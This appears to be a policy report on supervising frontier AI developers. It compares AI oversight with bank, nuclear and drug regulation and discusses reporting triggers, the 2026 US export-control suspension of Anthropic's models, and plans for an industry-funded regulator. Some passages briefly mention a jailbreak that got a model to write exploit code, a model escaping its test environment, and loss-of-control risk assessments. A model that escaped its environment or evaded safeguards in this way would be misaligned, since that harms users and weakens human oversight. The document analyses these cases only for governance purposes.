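For Mythos Preview, that rule would have required a report by about 10 March, four weeks before the announcement, if the model undermined the previous case on its first day of internal use. It would also require a report when a developer decides to give an old model access to more sensitive systems, a change that a capability test would miss. Delaney and colleagues keep a quarterly report as a backstop because many small changes can add up to a large one. If little had changed, the report could mostly repeat the last one, saving both sides work.

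The approach works only if the original argument is specific enough to be disproved. Suppose a developer argues that a model is safe because people review every change it makes to training software. If reviewers begin skipping changes, the argument clearly no longer holds. But if the developer argues only that its safeguards are "robust", almost no event would clearly disprove it. A regulator could ask developers to list, in each safety case, the facts that would make them withdraw it.

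Live feeds suit hazards with well-understood warning signs. A US nuclear plant must start sending the NRC automatic readings of conditions such as reactor temperature, coolant level and radiation within an hour of declaring an alert or a more serious emergency. The NRC does not collect these readings continuously from every plant. AI developers could open their monitoring records to officials during a serious incident, such as a model escaping its test environment. A permanent feed would be harder to justify, because officials would not know which patterns of alerts were dangerous, and hackers could target the government's copies of sensitive records as well as the developer's.

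### Who decides what is significant

Charnock and colleagues combine two of these schedules. A developer would report whenever its use of internal models changed significantly, or every 90 days, whichever came sooner. If it filed a report on 1 January 2027 and made a significant change on 10 February, it would report the change then, and its next report would be due by 11 May.

The developer would be the first to decide whether a change was significant. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to develop concrete triggers, and that frequent changes could tempt companies to rush their reports or file them improperly. A company could also measure rarely so that it found few changes, divide one large change into several small ones, or report every trivial change and leave officials to find the important one.

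Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research shows how much room for interpretation such a judgement leaves. In its public August report, the company said that AI was speeding up research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. In that version, the company's central estimate was just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Cotra, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), read the November evidence as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

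On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed in current ones. This could trouble a regulator even if everyone acted in good faith. If a rule required companies to report crossing the threshold, the reporting period could have started in July, in early November or on 10 November, depending on whose judgement counted.

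A numerical trigger would reduce the company's discretion, but a useful number is hard to choose. On the current trend, time horizons double about every 110 days. If the law required a report at each doubling, the 90-day report would usually fall due first, and the trigger would matter only after an unusually large jump. A trigger at 25 per cent growth would require a report about every five weeks, but METR's estimates for the strongest models are too imprecise to detect such a small change reliably.

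Triggers that depend on a company's actions are easier to apply. The law could require a report when a developer first uses a new model internally, lets a model alter training software without human approval, or removes a safeguard. Charnock and colleagues partly adopt this approach. They ask developers to report any new use of internal models for sensitive work, such as AI research, even when the developer believes the last safety case covers it. An official could check these events against access records and dates without first deciding how capable the model was.

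Developers would still have to judge whether to report some changes. A regulator could require them to keep a dated note of each decision not to report, with the reasons and the name of the manager who made it. An examiner could read the notes on a later visit and demand a report at once if the reasons were poor. The regulator should also have a deadline to accept a safety case, ask for more evidence or object, because Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had the findings they needed but no deadline for acting on them.

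## Whether reporting works without a licence to withhold

A deadline can force a regulator to answer a developer's report, but the answer matters little if the developer can ignore it. Banks, reactor operators and drug makers cannot ignore their regulators because they need their permission to do business. Sceptics argue that AI regulators have no comparable permission to withhold, which was broadly true in the United States until 12 June 2026, when a Commerce Department letter forced Anthropic to withdraw two of its models.

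### What the older regulators can refuse

A US bank needs a charter to open, and it could hardly keep depositors without deposit insurance, which the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation can end after notice and a hearing. Regulators seldom go that far, because a bank also needs their approval for ordinary plans, such as buying another bank. They can also limit a bank's growth. In 2016 Wells Fargo paid $185 million to settle claims that its staff had opened accounts without customers' permission. In 2018 the Federal Reserve capped the bank at its existing size until it improved its governance, and lifted the cap in June 2025.

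The NRC can suspend a reactor's licence or order the operator to shut it down. In 1987 it closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that control-room staff had slept on duty, and neither reactor ran again for about two years.

In 2009 the FDA stopped reviewing applications that relied on data from one factory of the Indian company Ranbaxy, because it had found falsified records there. A company that lies about one drug can therefore lose its chance to sell several others.

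A regulator's power to refuse permission can also give a firm a reason to lie. In 2001 the NRC prepared an order to shut the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio for an inspection, but the operator persuaded the agency to let the reactor run until February 2002. Weeks after it shut, workers found that acid had almost eaten through its steel lid. The operator later admitted that its employees had knowingly given the NRC false information, and agreed to pay $28 million.

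Whether a firm benefits from reporting a fault depends on how much reporting would cost, how likely officials are to discover a concealed fault, and what penalty they can impose. Suppose that reporting a fault would delay a product and cost the firm $20 million, and that officials discover half of all concealed faults. The firm would save money on average by hiding the fault unless the penalty exceeded $40 million. A regulator that can withhold a licence can impose a very large penalty, but it can also make reporting more expensive.

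### The fines in the AI laws

California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation of SB 53. New York's will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the RAISE Act and up to $3 million for each later one. If courts treated each missing summary as a separate violation, a developer that skipped all four quarterly summaries in a year could owe $4 million in California and $10 million in New York. A $1 million fine is less than one day's revenue for any company that earns enough to count as a large developer. By comparison, a national bank that knowingly files a false report can owe more than $2 million for each day it leaves the report uncorrected.

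The state fines are small, but developers also have little to lose by reporting honestly. A truthful summary in California would not delay a model, because the officials who receive it have no power to stop a release. Developers might worry more that a candid filing would leak, or that a plaintiff would quote it in court.

The European Commission has much more power over general-purpose models. It can now fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it for refusing. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the company its preliminary findings and a chance to reply. However, developers do not need the Commission's approval to release a model. Those that put models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make them comply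 with the Act.

### How the US government stopped a release

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It told agencies to design a voluntary framework for reviewing powerful new models. A developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days (Arnold & Porter, *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight*, 2026).

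The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. This is narrower than a ban on licensing, because it limits only that section, and another clause preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws. The law firm also noticed that the order does not say what happens to a developer that declines to take part.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave a small group of partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. According to RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026), an unnamed official told Axios that the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release and the company had declined.

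The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using either model. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone.

#### The legal basis for the letter

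Export controls require companies to get a government licence before sending certain goods or technology abroad. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs such a licence. Just Security notes that the department had used these letters fairly regularly to restrict semiconductor exports to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for a letter that covered every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

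An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog raises the more basic legal question of whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt. If courts decided that it does not, the department would have much less power over models used over the internet.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters in the Miami Herald. The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards, that got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same flaws and that every model tested could reproduce the exploit.

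#### How the controls ended

The department let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. Anthropic says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests frontier AI models, judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

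Lutnick's letter of 30 June listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the letter gave no criteria for reimposing the controls and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

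#### OpenAI's release and the unpublished framework

The administration next asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models to government-approved partners. This was the first time it had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI opened a preview to about 20 companies on 26 June. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the company acted at the government's request and that such a process should not become the long-term default.

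On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had cleared the models for wide release after CAISI tested them. They went on general sale two days later. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had made "many changes" during the talks but did not describe them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*).

The White House finished its framework by the order's August deadline but did not publish it. The tests and thresholds are classified. The framework itself is not, but the White House would not disclose its contents. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Developers of open-source models were largely left out of the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), and groups from the left and right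 called for publication. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, set out what remained unknown in *The Many Open Questions* (2026). The public could not tell which models the framework covered or who had access to it.

On 30 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment with the White House. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that it included internal controls and independent audits. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, adds that it covered oversight by company boards. An auditor could check these promises, but the accord is voluntary, so it creates no licence that an official could withhold.

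### Licensing in practice or a voluntary scheme

Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government now licenses frontier models in practice, although no single step created a licensing regime. The administration sets the standards, helps choose who gets early access, and influences when the public can use a model. He thinks OpenAI could hardly treat the government's request as optional two weeks after the action against Anthropic. He mainly fears that a president could abuse this power by favouring one company, or by giving one political party early access to a powerful model, without the public finding out.

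The White House rejects this description. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an official said of GPT-5.6, "No such permission is required or granted." The official said companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models, and that any tests or meetings with government experts are voluntary.

Testimony from the administration's own export-control chief makes that position harder to accept. At a House committee hearing in July, a member asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, how the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models if they did not follow the order's pathway (S&P Global, 2026).

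The system still lacks much of what makes a licence useful to its holder. A reactor operator knows what it must show to get a licence, and the NRC normally has to give reasons and offer a hearing before it takes the licence away. A developer that cooperates with the White House gets no such protection. The government can now stop releases, but it has not taken on a regulator's duty to say what would be acceptable.

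Some critics of the June action still think the government needs such a power. Conner says the restrictions on Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that Congress may need to let the president restrict a model temporarily. He would add mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision. Anthropic objected to the directive but also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. These critics mainly dispute who should hold the power and under what rules.

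### Candour or caution

The threat of another letter gives developers a reason to talk to officials. Anthropic has promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share its threat reports before publication, and give officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. These promises go further than SB 53, which would not generally require a developer to report a jailbreak that had hurt nobody. If Anthropic hid something it had promised to report, the department could bring back the export controls.

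The same threat gives developers a reason to limit what they learn or write down. Anthropic lost 18 days of sales over the Fable jailbreak, even though more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the danger overstated. A developer whose own testers found something similar could not look up whether it would lead to another suspension. Its lawyers might advise staff to keep early doubts out of email, or to test less before a launch. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also warns that companies that join the voluntary framework may face more probing questions about their training data and test results.

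It is too early to know which effect is stronger. The number of meetings between developers and officials has clearly grown, but nobody outside the companies can count the warnings that staff decided not to record. Kessler's threat also concerns companies that stay outside the framework, so it gives little evidence of how officials would treat a company that joined and then volunteered bad news.

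When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a system for reporting near misses in 1975, pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA has collected the reports since 1976 and removes the names. The FAA generally waives penalties for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents. Pilots still need a licence, so a regulator can keep the power to refuse one and still get honest reports if it promises in advance how it will treat people who come forward.

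An AI regulator could similarly promise that it would still act on a dangerous finding, but would be more lenient if the developer had reported the problem promptly than if outsiders had found it. Developers would have a reason to report a jailbreak if doing so led to a few weeks' delay and concealing it led to a much longer suspension. The regulator would have to publish that policy before developers could rely on it, and the White House has not published its framework.

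### Models used only inside a company

Control over releases has less effect on a model that the developer never intends to release. The executive order lets developers ask officials about models still in development, but it counts the 30-day access period back from the date the developer plans to share the model with partners. If the order had applied to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, government access could have started on 8 March at the earliest. By then, an early version had been available inside the company for 12 days. A model with no planned release would have no start date for government access.

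Export controls reach a little further, because US rules can treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export even inside the United States. That is why the June directive covered Anthropic's foreign employees. But it left American employees free to use both models, so a developer could have kept using such a model to automate AI research as long as only Americans had access. The directive was therefore a poor tool for supervising the company's own use of the technology.

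Officials might still use their power over releases to ask about internal models. A developer that depends on customers has to keep releasing products, and it may answer questions about an internal system to avoid trouble with the next launch. The FDA has similar leverage over drug makers with other drugs in development. Officials' leverage over a developer would weaken if it could earn more by using its best model privately than by selling it. A reactor licence does not have this weakness, because the operator needs it to run the plant. ARI's proposed emergency orders would be closer to a reactor licence, since they could stop internal use directly.

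### Substitutes for a licence

#### Federal Trade Commission subpoenas

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, does not license AI developers, but it can compel them to produce documents. In October 2026, CBS News said the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for records on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

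Subpoenas can therefore supply a right that SB 53 lacks, the right to demand more information. But the FTC is investigating possible unfair or deceptive practices, so it may have trouble justifying questions about an internal model that no consumer has used or heard about. It also generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice unless the company broke a specific rule or an earlier order.

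Such an order can impose years of reporting, but the reports can still miss serious failures. A 2012 FTC order required Facebook to have outside experts assess its privacy programme every two years. In 2017 the accounting firm PwC found the programme effective over a period in which Facebook learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data. In 2019 Facebook paid $5 billion for breaking the order, a penalty large enough to matter but imposed long after the reports could have helped.

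#### Government contracts

A government agency can write reporting duties into a contract without waiting for Congress. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly lies to get paid can owe three times the government's loss, and an employee who exposes the fraud can receive a share of the money recovered. For a developer with large federal contracts, that liability could be a stronger deterrent than a $1 million fine.

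The weakness is that officials may use a contract for purposes unrelated to safety. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. A federal appeals court upheld the label in September by two votes to one, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. A company in such a dispute might fear that its customer would use a candid safety report against it. A developer can also avoid the duties by not selling to the government.

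#### Liability

Courts can make a developer hand over internal documents and pay for the harm it caused. Unlike the penalties in SB 53, damages have no fixed ceiling, so a developer that expects to be liable for a disaster has good reason to prevent it. But a frank internal warning may become the plaintiff's best evidence. Liability can therefore encourage safety while discouraging the written records a supervisor would want to read. Legal confidentiality for reports would reduce this conflict only if it also kept them out of civil cases.

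#### Whistleblower protection

Employees can reveal what a company has left out of its filings, including facts about models that outsiders have never seen. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, but it protects only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who noticed a problem might not be covered. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting such dangers.

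California does not pay whistleblowers under SB 53. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. Even if California paid 30 per cent, an employee who exposed one violation would receive at most $300,000, which may not compensate for a lost career in a small industry. Whistleblowers are still valuable because they make concealment riskier. In the earlier example of a $20 million delay, raising the chance of discovery from 50 to 80 per cent would cut the penalty needed to deter a lie from $40 million to $25 million.

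#### The FRONTIER Act

Congress could replace these partial substitutes with a federal law. Conner describes the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to address some of the problems that the June restrictions exposed. The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December 2026. If the current Congress does not pass it before that Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

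## Whether regulators can find the expertise, and the plan for an industry-staffed body

Any law that makes developers report to the government needs officials who can understand the reports. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studied seven US security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It identified four elements that a regime needs, including an overseer with enough authority, resources and expertise. Where any element was weak, fewer companies complied. Expertise in AI is especially hard for regulators to find, because many of the people who have it work for the companies under supervision.

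### How the offices compare in size

| Office | Date | Staff or funding |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve teams at the largest banks | 2014 | 15 to 20 people for each of eight bank groups |
| NRC resident inspectors | 2025 | Usually two or more at each plant |
| FDA drug centre | 2024 | More than 5,000 people for the whole industry |
| UK AI Security Institute | 2025 | More than 100 technical staff |
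| EU AI Office | 2025 | More than 125 people, some of whom promote AI rather than regulate it |
| CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Up to $10 million from Congress |
| California Office of Emergency Services | 2026 | SB 53 does not require it to hire AI specialists |
| New York's new office | From 2027 | Developers will pay its costs |

The eight Federal Reserve teams had 120 to 160 people in total, so the British institute is not small by comparison. It has also shown that a government office can find faults that a developer missed. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, notes that the institute received OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch and found a universal jailbreak, which works across many kinds of request. But the institute sees unreleased models because developers agree to show them, and its staff test models rather than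 examine companies.

A large team of examiners can still miss serious problems. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency had more than 60 examiners at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when one unit of the bank lost over $6 billion on complex trades. Early that year, the bank left the unit's figures out of its regular reports, and the examiners did not ask for them until newspapers wrote about the trades.

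Established regulators also have trouble filling posts. Signature Bank in New York failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) later found that since 2020, about 40 per cent of the large-bank posts in its New York office had been vacant or filled by temporary staff. As a result, the agency had delayed or dropped some of its reviews of Signature. An AI regulator hiring in San Francisco would face stronger competition for staff than the FDIC did in New York.

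### Pay

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) gives roughly $1 million a year as a benchmark for hiring a high-quality AI engineer. The top salary on the general US federal pay scale was $195,200 in 2025, about a fifth of that. That year, the UK AI Security Institute advertised technical jobs at £65,000 to £145,000. At Thomas's benchmark, the $10 million that Congress allowed CAISI's predecessor would have paid for about ten engineers for a year, with nothing left for computing power.

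The British institute filled its posts anyway, and its recruits included senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some experts will accept much lower pay for interesting work in the public interest. They may be less willing to accept it for years of reading quarterly filings, and there may not be enough willing experts to staff offices in Washington, Brussels, Sacramento and New York at once.

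Governments can narrow the gap without creating a private body. Since 1989, Congress has let the main federal bank regulators set their own pay scales, and the OCC and FDIC are funded by charges to banks instead of yearly appropriations. The NRC recovers nearly all its budget from the companies it regulates. In fiscal year 2025, the FDA charged drug makers more than $4 million for a new drug application that included clinical data. An AI agency could similarly charge developers, as New York will. But none of these federal agencies pays its examiners close to $1 million.

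### What a small office can do with a confidential report

A regulator could review developers' summaries and follow up on them without a laboratory or a team of engineers. If six developers each filed a summary every quarter, one official could read the year's 24 summaries in a few weeks. That official could see which were late, compare each with the developer's previous filing and published safety plan, and, if the law allowed follow-up questions, ask about anything missing. If two developers reported the same weakness, the official could warn the other four.

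Checking whether a summary is true takes much longer. METR's study of the pace of research at Anthropic took about two and a half people 11 weeks, or 27.5 person-weeks. Giving six developers the same scrutiny every quarter would take 660 person-weeks a year, or about 15 people working 44 weeks each. That is no more than one of the Federal Reserve's bank teams. A regulator would need more than 15, because METR examined a single question at a company that wanted to cooperate. Even so, the main difficulty is finding a few dozen people with the right skills, rather than paying for thousands.

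Collecting reports that nobody can assess also has a drawback. If a developer disclosed a danger in vague terms and officials did not respond, the developer could later tell a court that the government had known and raised no objection.

### Capture and the remedies banks' regulators use

Capture means that regulators come to serve the firms they oversee. This can happen without bribery, because officials who spend years with a company may start to see problems as its managers do, or hope to work there. In 2009, David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, studied the Federal Reserve Bank of New York at its president's request. He found that its supervisors had been too deferential to banks and that staff were afraid to speak up.

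Bank regulators try to prevent capture by rotating staff. The OCC generally replaces the head of each large-bank team every five years. The NRC likewise limits resident inspectors to seven years at one plant. A 2004 law also bars a senior examiner from working for a bank for one year after leaving the agency that examined it. Congress passed the law after the lead examiner at Riggs Bank in Washington took a job there. Riggs later pleaded guilty to failing to report suspicious transactions.

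The evidence that moves from regulators to banks corrupt supervision is mixed. In a 2014 study of thousands of careers, the economists David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi found that more US bank regulators left for banks when enforcement was strict. This suggests that banks were hiring people who understood the rules rather than rewarding leniency, though it doesn't rule out individual cases like Riggs.

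Cooling-off periods suit banking because a former examiner has thousands of other banks to work for. If six developers employ most of the experts, an official banned from joining one could still take its secrets to the other five. A one-year ban on joining any of the six would cost an engineer up to $1 million in pay, so fewer people would apply to the regulator unless the government paid them during the ban.

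Rotating officials between developers has a similar drawback. An official who moved to a new developer every three years would know three companies well after nine years. The official could compare their safety practices, but would also know their training methods, which are much easier to memorize than a bank's loan book. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes one way to limit this risk. METR sorts information into six levels, restricts details of unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, and has them use codenames. A regulator that copied these barriers would protect secrets better but lose much of the comparison that makes rotation useful.

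Recruits from developers often own shares in their former employer, which creates another conflict of interest. US criminal law already bars federal officials from working on matters that affect their own investments, so these recruits would have to sell their shares or stay out of the cases they know best. The Council on Foreign Relations proposal favours training new people, with scholarships in return for public service, stable careers, and conflict rules that stop evaluators from treating the job as a step towards working for a developer. This is sensible, but it would take years to produce experienced examiners.

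### The case for a body that industry pays for and helps to staff

Several AI executives and US officials want to avoid the government's hiring problem by creating a self-regulatory organisation, a private, industry-funded body that makes and enforces rules for its members under a government agency's oversight. Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which has about 4,000 staff and regulates US securities brokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Most brokers that deal with the public must belong to it.

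The best-known proposal came in July 2026 from Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* called for a standards body whose board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Industry would provide most of the money, so that the body could afford top researchers and the computing power for large tests. At first, developers would voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before going on sale in the United States. The body would revise its tests about every quarter and eventually write secret ones, so that developers could not train their models to pass them.

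Hassabis's plan mainly covers testing before release, so it would do little about models that stay inside a company. Under Thomas's design, a model would have to pass safety tests even if only its developer used it, and the body's staff would examine how developers chose data, trained models and monitored them. Each developer would name safety officers, who would sit on a joint committee with direct access to the body's board. The body could license the officers, giving them a professional standing that did not depend on their employer.

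Thomas wants the body to have its own full-time staff and borrow employees from developers only for the committees that draft rules. Independent board members would outnumber industry members by two or three. A candidate for an independent seat would need majority support from both groups, and the supervising agency could veto the choice. Developers would jointly elect the industry members instead of each having a seat. These rules would make it hard for one company to control the board.

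The industry-staffed body is also meant to be independent of the president. Gadinis writes that since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. Thomas argues that independence now has to come from a private board that the president cannot dismiss. The president would still have some influence, because the supervising agency would approve the body's rules and budget. Thomas would therefore limit the agency's power to edit rules, require it to give reasons, and let courts settle disputes.

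Nuclear power provides good evidence that industry staff can judge one another strictly. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations evaluates plants partly with experts on loan from other plants. Chief executives learn how their plants compare, and the industry's insurer takes the results into account. Each owner has a reason to care about safety at the others' plants, because another accident like Three Mile Island could close them all. AI developers share some of that interest, but they compete more directly than power companies that serve different regions, so lending an engineer to inspect a rival would be riskier. The institute also works alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can shut down a plant that ignores the institute's advice.

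Thomas accepts that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency the same advantages, including industry funding, freedom from the general pay scale, faster rule-making and expert committees. His claim that it never has in practice is too strong, since the OCC and FDIC already have the first two. He is more persuasive in arguing that Congress would not let civil servants earn $1 million a year.

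### Whether constitutional safeguards would bring back delay

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agrees that FINRA's model has appeal but doubts that it would stay fast. When Congress first regulated stock exchanges in 1934, it let them govern themselves, with the SEC ready to step in if needed. Self-regulation left gaps, so in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to approve and change the exchanges' rules and to review their disciplinary decisions. Private bodies still did the daily work, but under increasing federal control.

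The Constitution limits Congress's ability to give coercive power to private parties, and the more power a private body has over unwilling firms, the more government supervision it needs. In *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court held at a preliminary stage that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the case. Blocking a frontier model could cost a developer billions of dollars, so courts would probably demand similar safeguards. Cato argues that these safeguards would bring back the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

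The SEC has 45 days to rule on most proposed FINRA rules that need its approval, but it can take up to 240 if it has doubts. Approving an AI body's rules could take as long. On METR's current trend, AI time horizons would grow to about 1.3 times their length in 45 days and about 4.6 times in 240. However, some FINRA rules take effect as soon as FINRA files them, and a statute for AI could let updated tests do the same.

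Cato itself proposes something similar. Routine audits and technical updates could go ahead quickly, and only decisions to block a model or impose another heavy penalty would require the fullest procedures. Congress could also set deadlines for review and decide whether developers may release a model under temporary safeguards while they appeal. On this view, the objection applies mainly to a body that licenses models. A body that inspected companies and set the format of their reports would raise fewer constitutional problems, though Cato would still want a federal agency to make or promptly review decisions that force a company to disclose information.

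Cato would split the work among several private bodies. One for cyber risks might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services, with CAISI setting minimum standards for both. This would use expertise the government already has but spread scarce AI specialists across more employers. No existing department is responsible for the risk of a developer losing control of its own model, and Cato does not say which agency would oversee it.

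### Who pays the evaluator

The Council on Foreign Relations piece says a FINRA-style body could be reasonable, but compares industry funding to the arrangement before 2008 in which companies that issued mortgage securities paid credit-rating agencies to rate them. An agency that gave a poor rating could lose the business to a competitor, and the agencies gave their highest ratings to many securities that later collapsed.

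A single AI body with compulsory membership would be less exposed to this pressure, because a developer could not take its business elsewhere. Thomas would reduce it further by charging companies that provide computing power, with legal limits on how much the charge could rise or fall. Google would still pay, since it sells computing power as well as training models, but it could not cut off the money after a bad result. The comparison fits Hassabis's voluntary stage much better, because developers could stop submitting models to a body that embarrassed them. It also fits Cato's plan if several evaluators could compete for the same developer, and Cato acknowledges that companies might look for the easiest one.

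Under the Council on Foreign Relations proposal, industry money would not go to whoever defines what counts as safe. Developers could pay for shared testing equipment, while public-interest organisations tested the models. Any agreement would commit a company to provide both money and access, including access to internal systems, for several years, so that it could not quietly withdraw either. Independent evaluators can otherwise study only what developers let them see, a problem that board seats alone cannot fix.

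Independence and expertise would not guarantee good results. FINRA and its predecessor received credible warnings about Allen Stanford's $7 billion investment fraud years before it collapsed in 2009, but failed to act. The SEC also failed to act on credible warnings, which suggests that neither a private body nor a government agency has a clear advantage in spotting fraud.

### A stalled plan

In July 2026, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator modelled on FINRA. According to the story, which Claims Journal carried as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), the body would report to the SEC. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, and President Trump had not yet seen it. Fortune (2026) describes the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory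 organisations, which gives the choice a legal basis. But the SEC lacks the technical staff and security clearances to judge a model's hacking or biological abilities, so Thomas would build the supervisor from part of CAISI.

The administration then circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory body, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In mid-September, Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Gadinis writes that by then, under the Treasury's version, the body would have reported to a Treasury official. Hassabis had hoped a body would be operating before the end of 2026.

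Others want the government to hold more of the power. Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, able to block releases from its first day, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026). In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups asked for mandatory independent audits and binding standards set by the government instead of AI companies. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) accepts that a self-regulatory body could be part of the system but never all of it.

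Gadinis proposes a private standards board and a corps of auditors, with no new federal regulator. He points to the board that writes international accounting standards, which more than 140 jurisdictions now require. The board became independent of the profession that had created it in 2001, and its members gave up their ties to accounting firms. A committee of securities regulators can veto appointments but does not write the rules. Accounting offers weaker support for relying on auditors. The United States had detailed accounting standards when the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, but Enron's auditor had approved misleading accounts. Congress then created a board, overseen by the SEC, to inspect audit firms.

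### Outside reviewers

Independent researchers have already done some of what an industry body would do. In February and March 2026, METR assessed the risk of losing control of frontier models at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. METR's law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026), says that METR had technical access to each company's models and saw private information about their capabilities, behaviour and safeguards. METR wrote a confidential report for each company and published a general one. Gadinis notes that METR had access to unreleased models at all four companies for a month.

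Bank supervisors use a similar method called a horizontal review, in which they ask several banks the same questions at the same time so that weak answers stand out. An examiner who knows only one company may mistake a poor practice for a normal one. METR's exercise showed that a small non-profit can organise such a comparison in AI even though it has no power to withhold a licence and there is no agreed measure of safety. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* recommends the exercise as a model for Congress, partly because the companies had no right to approve the final report.

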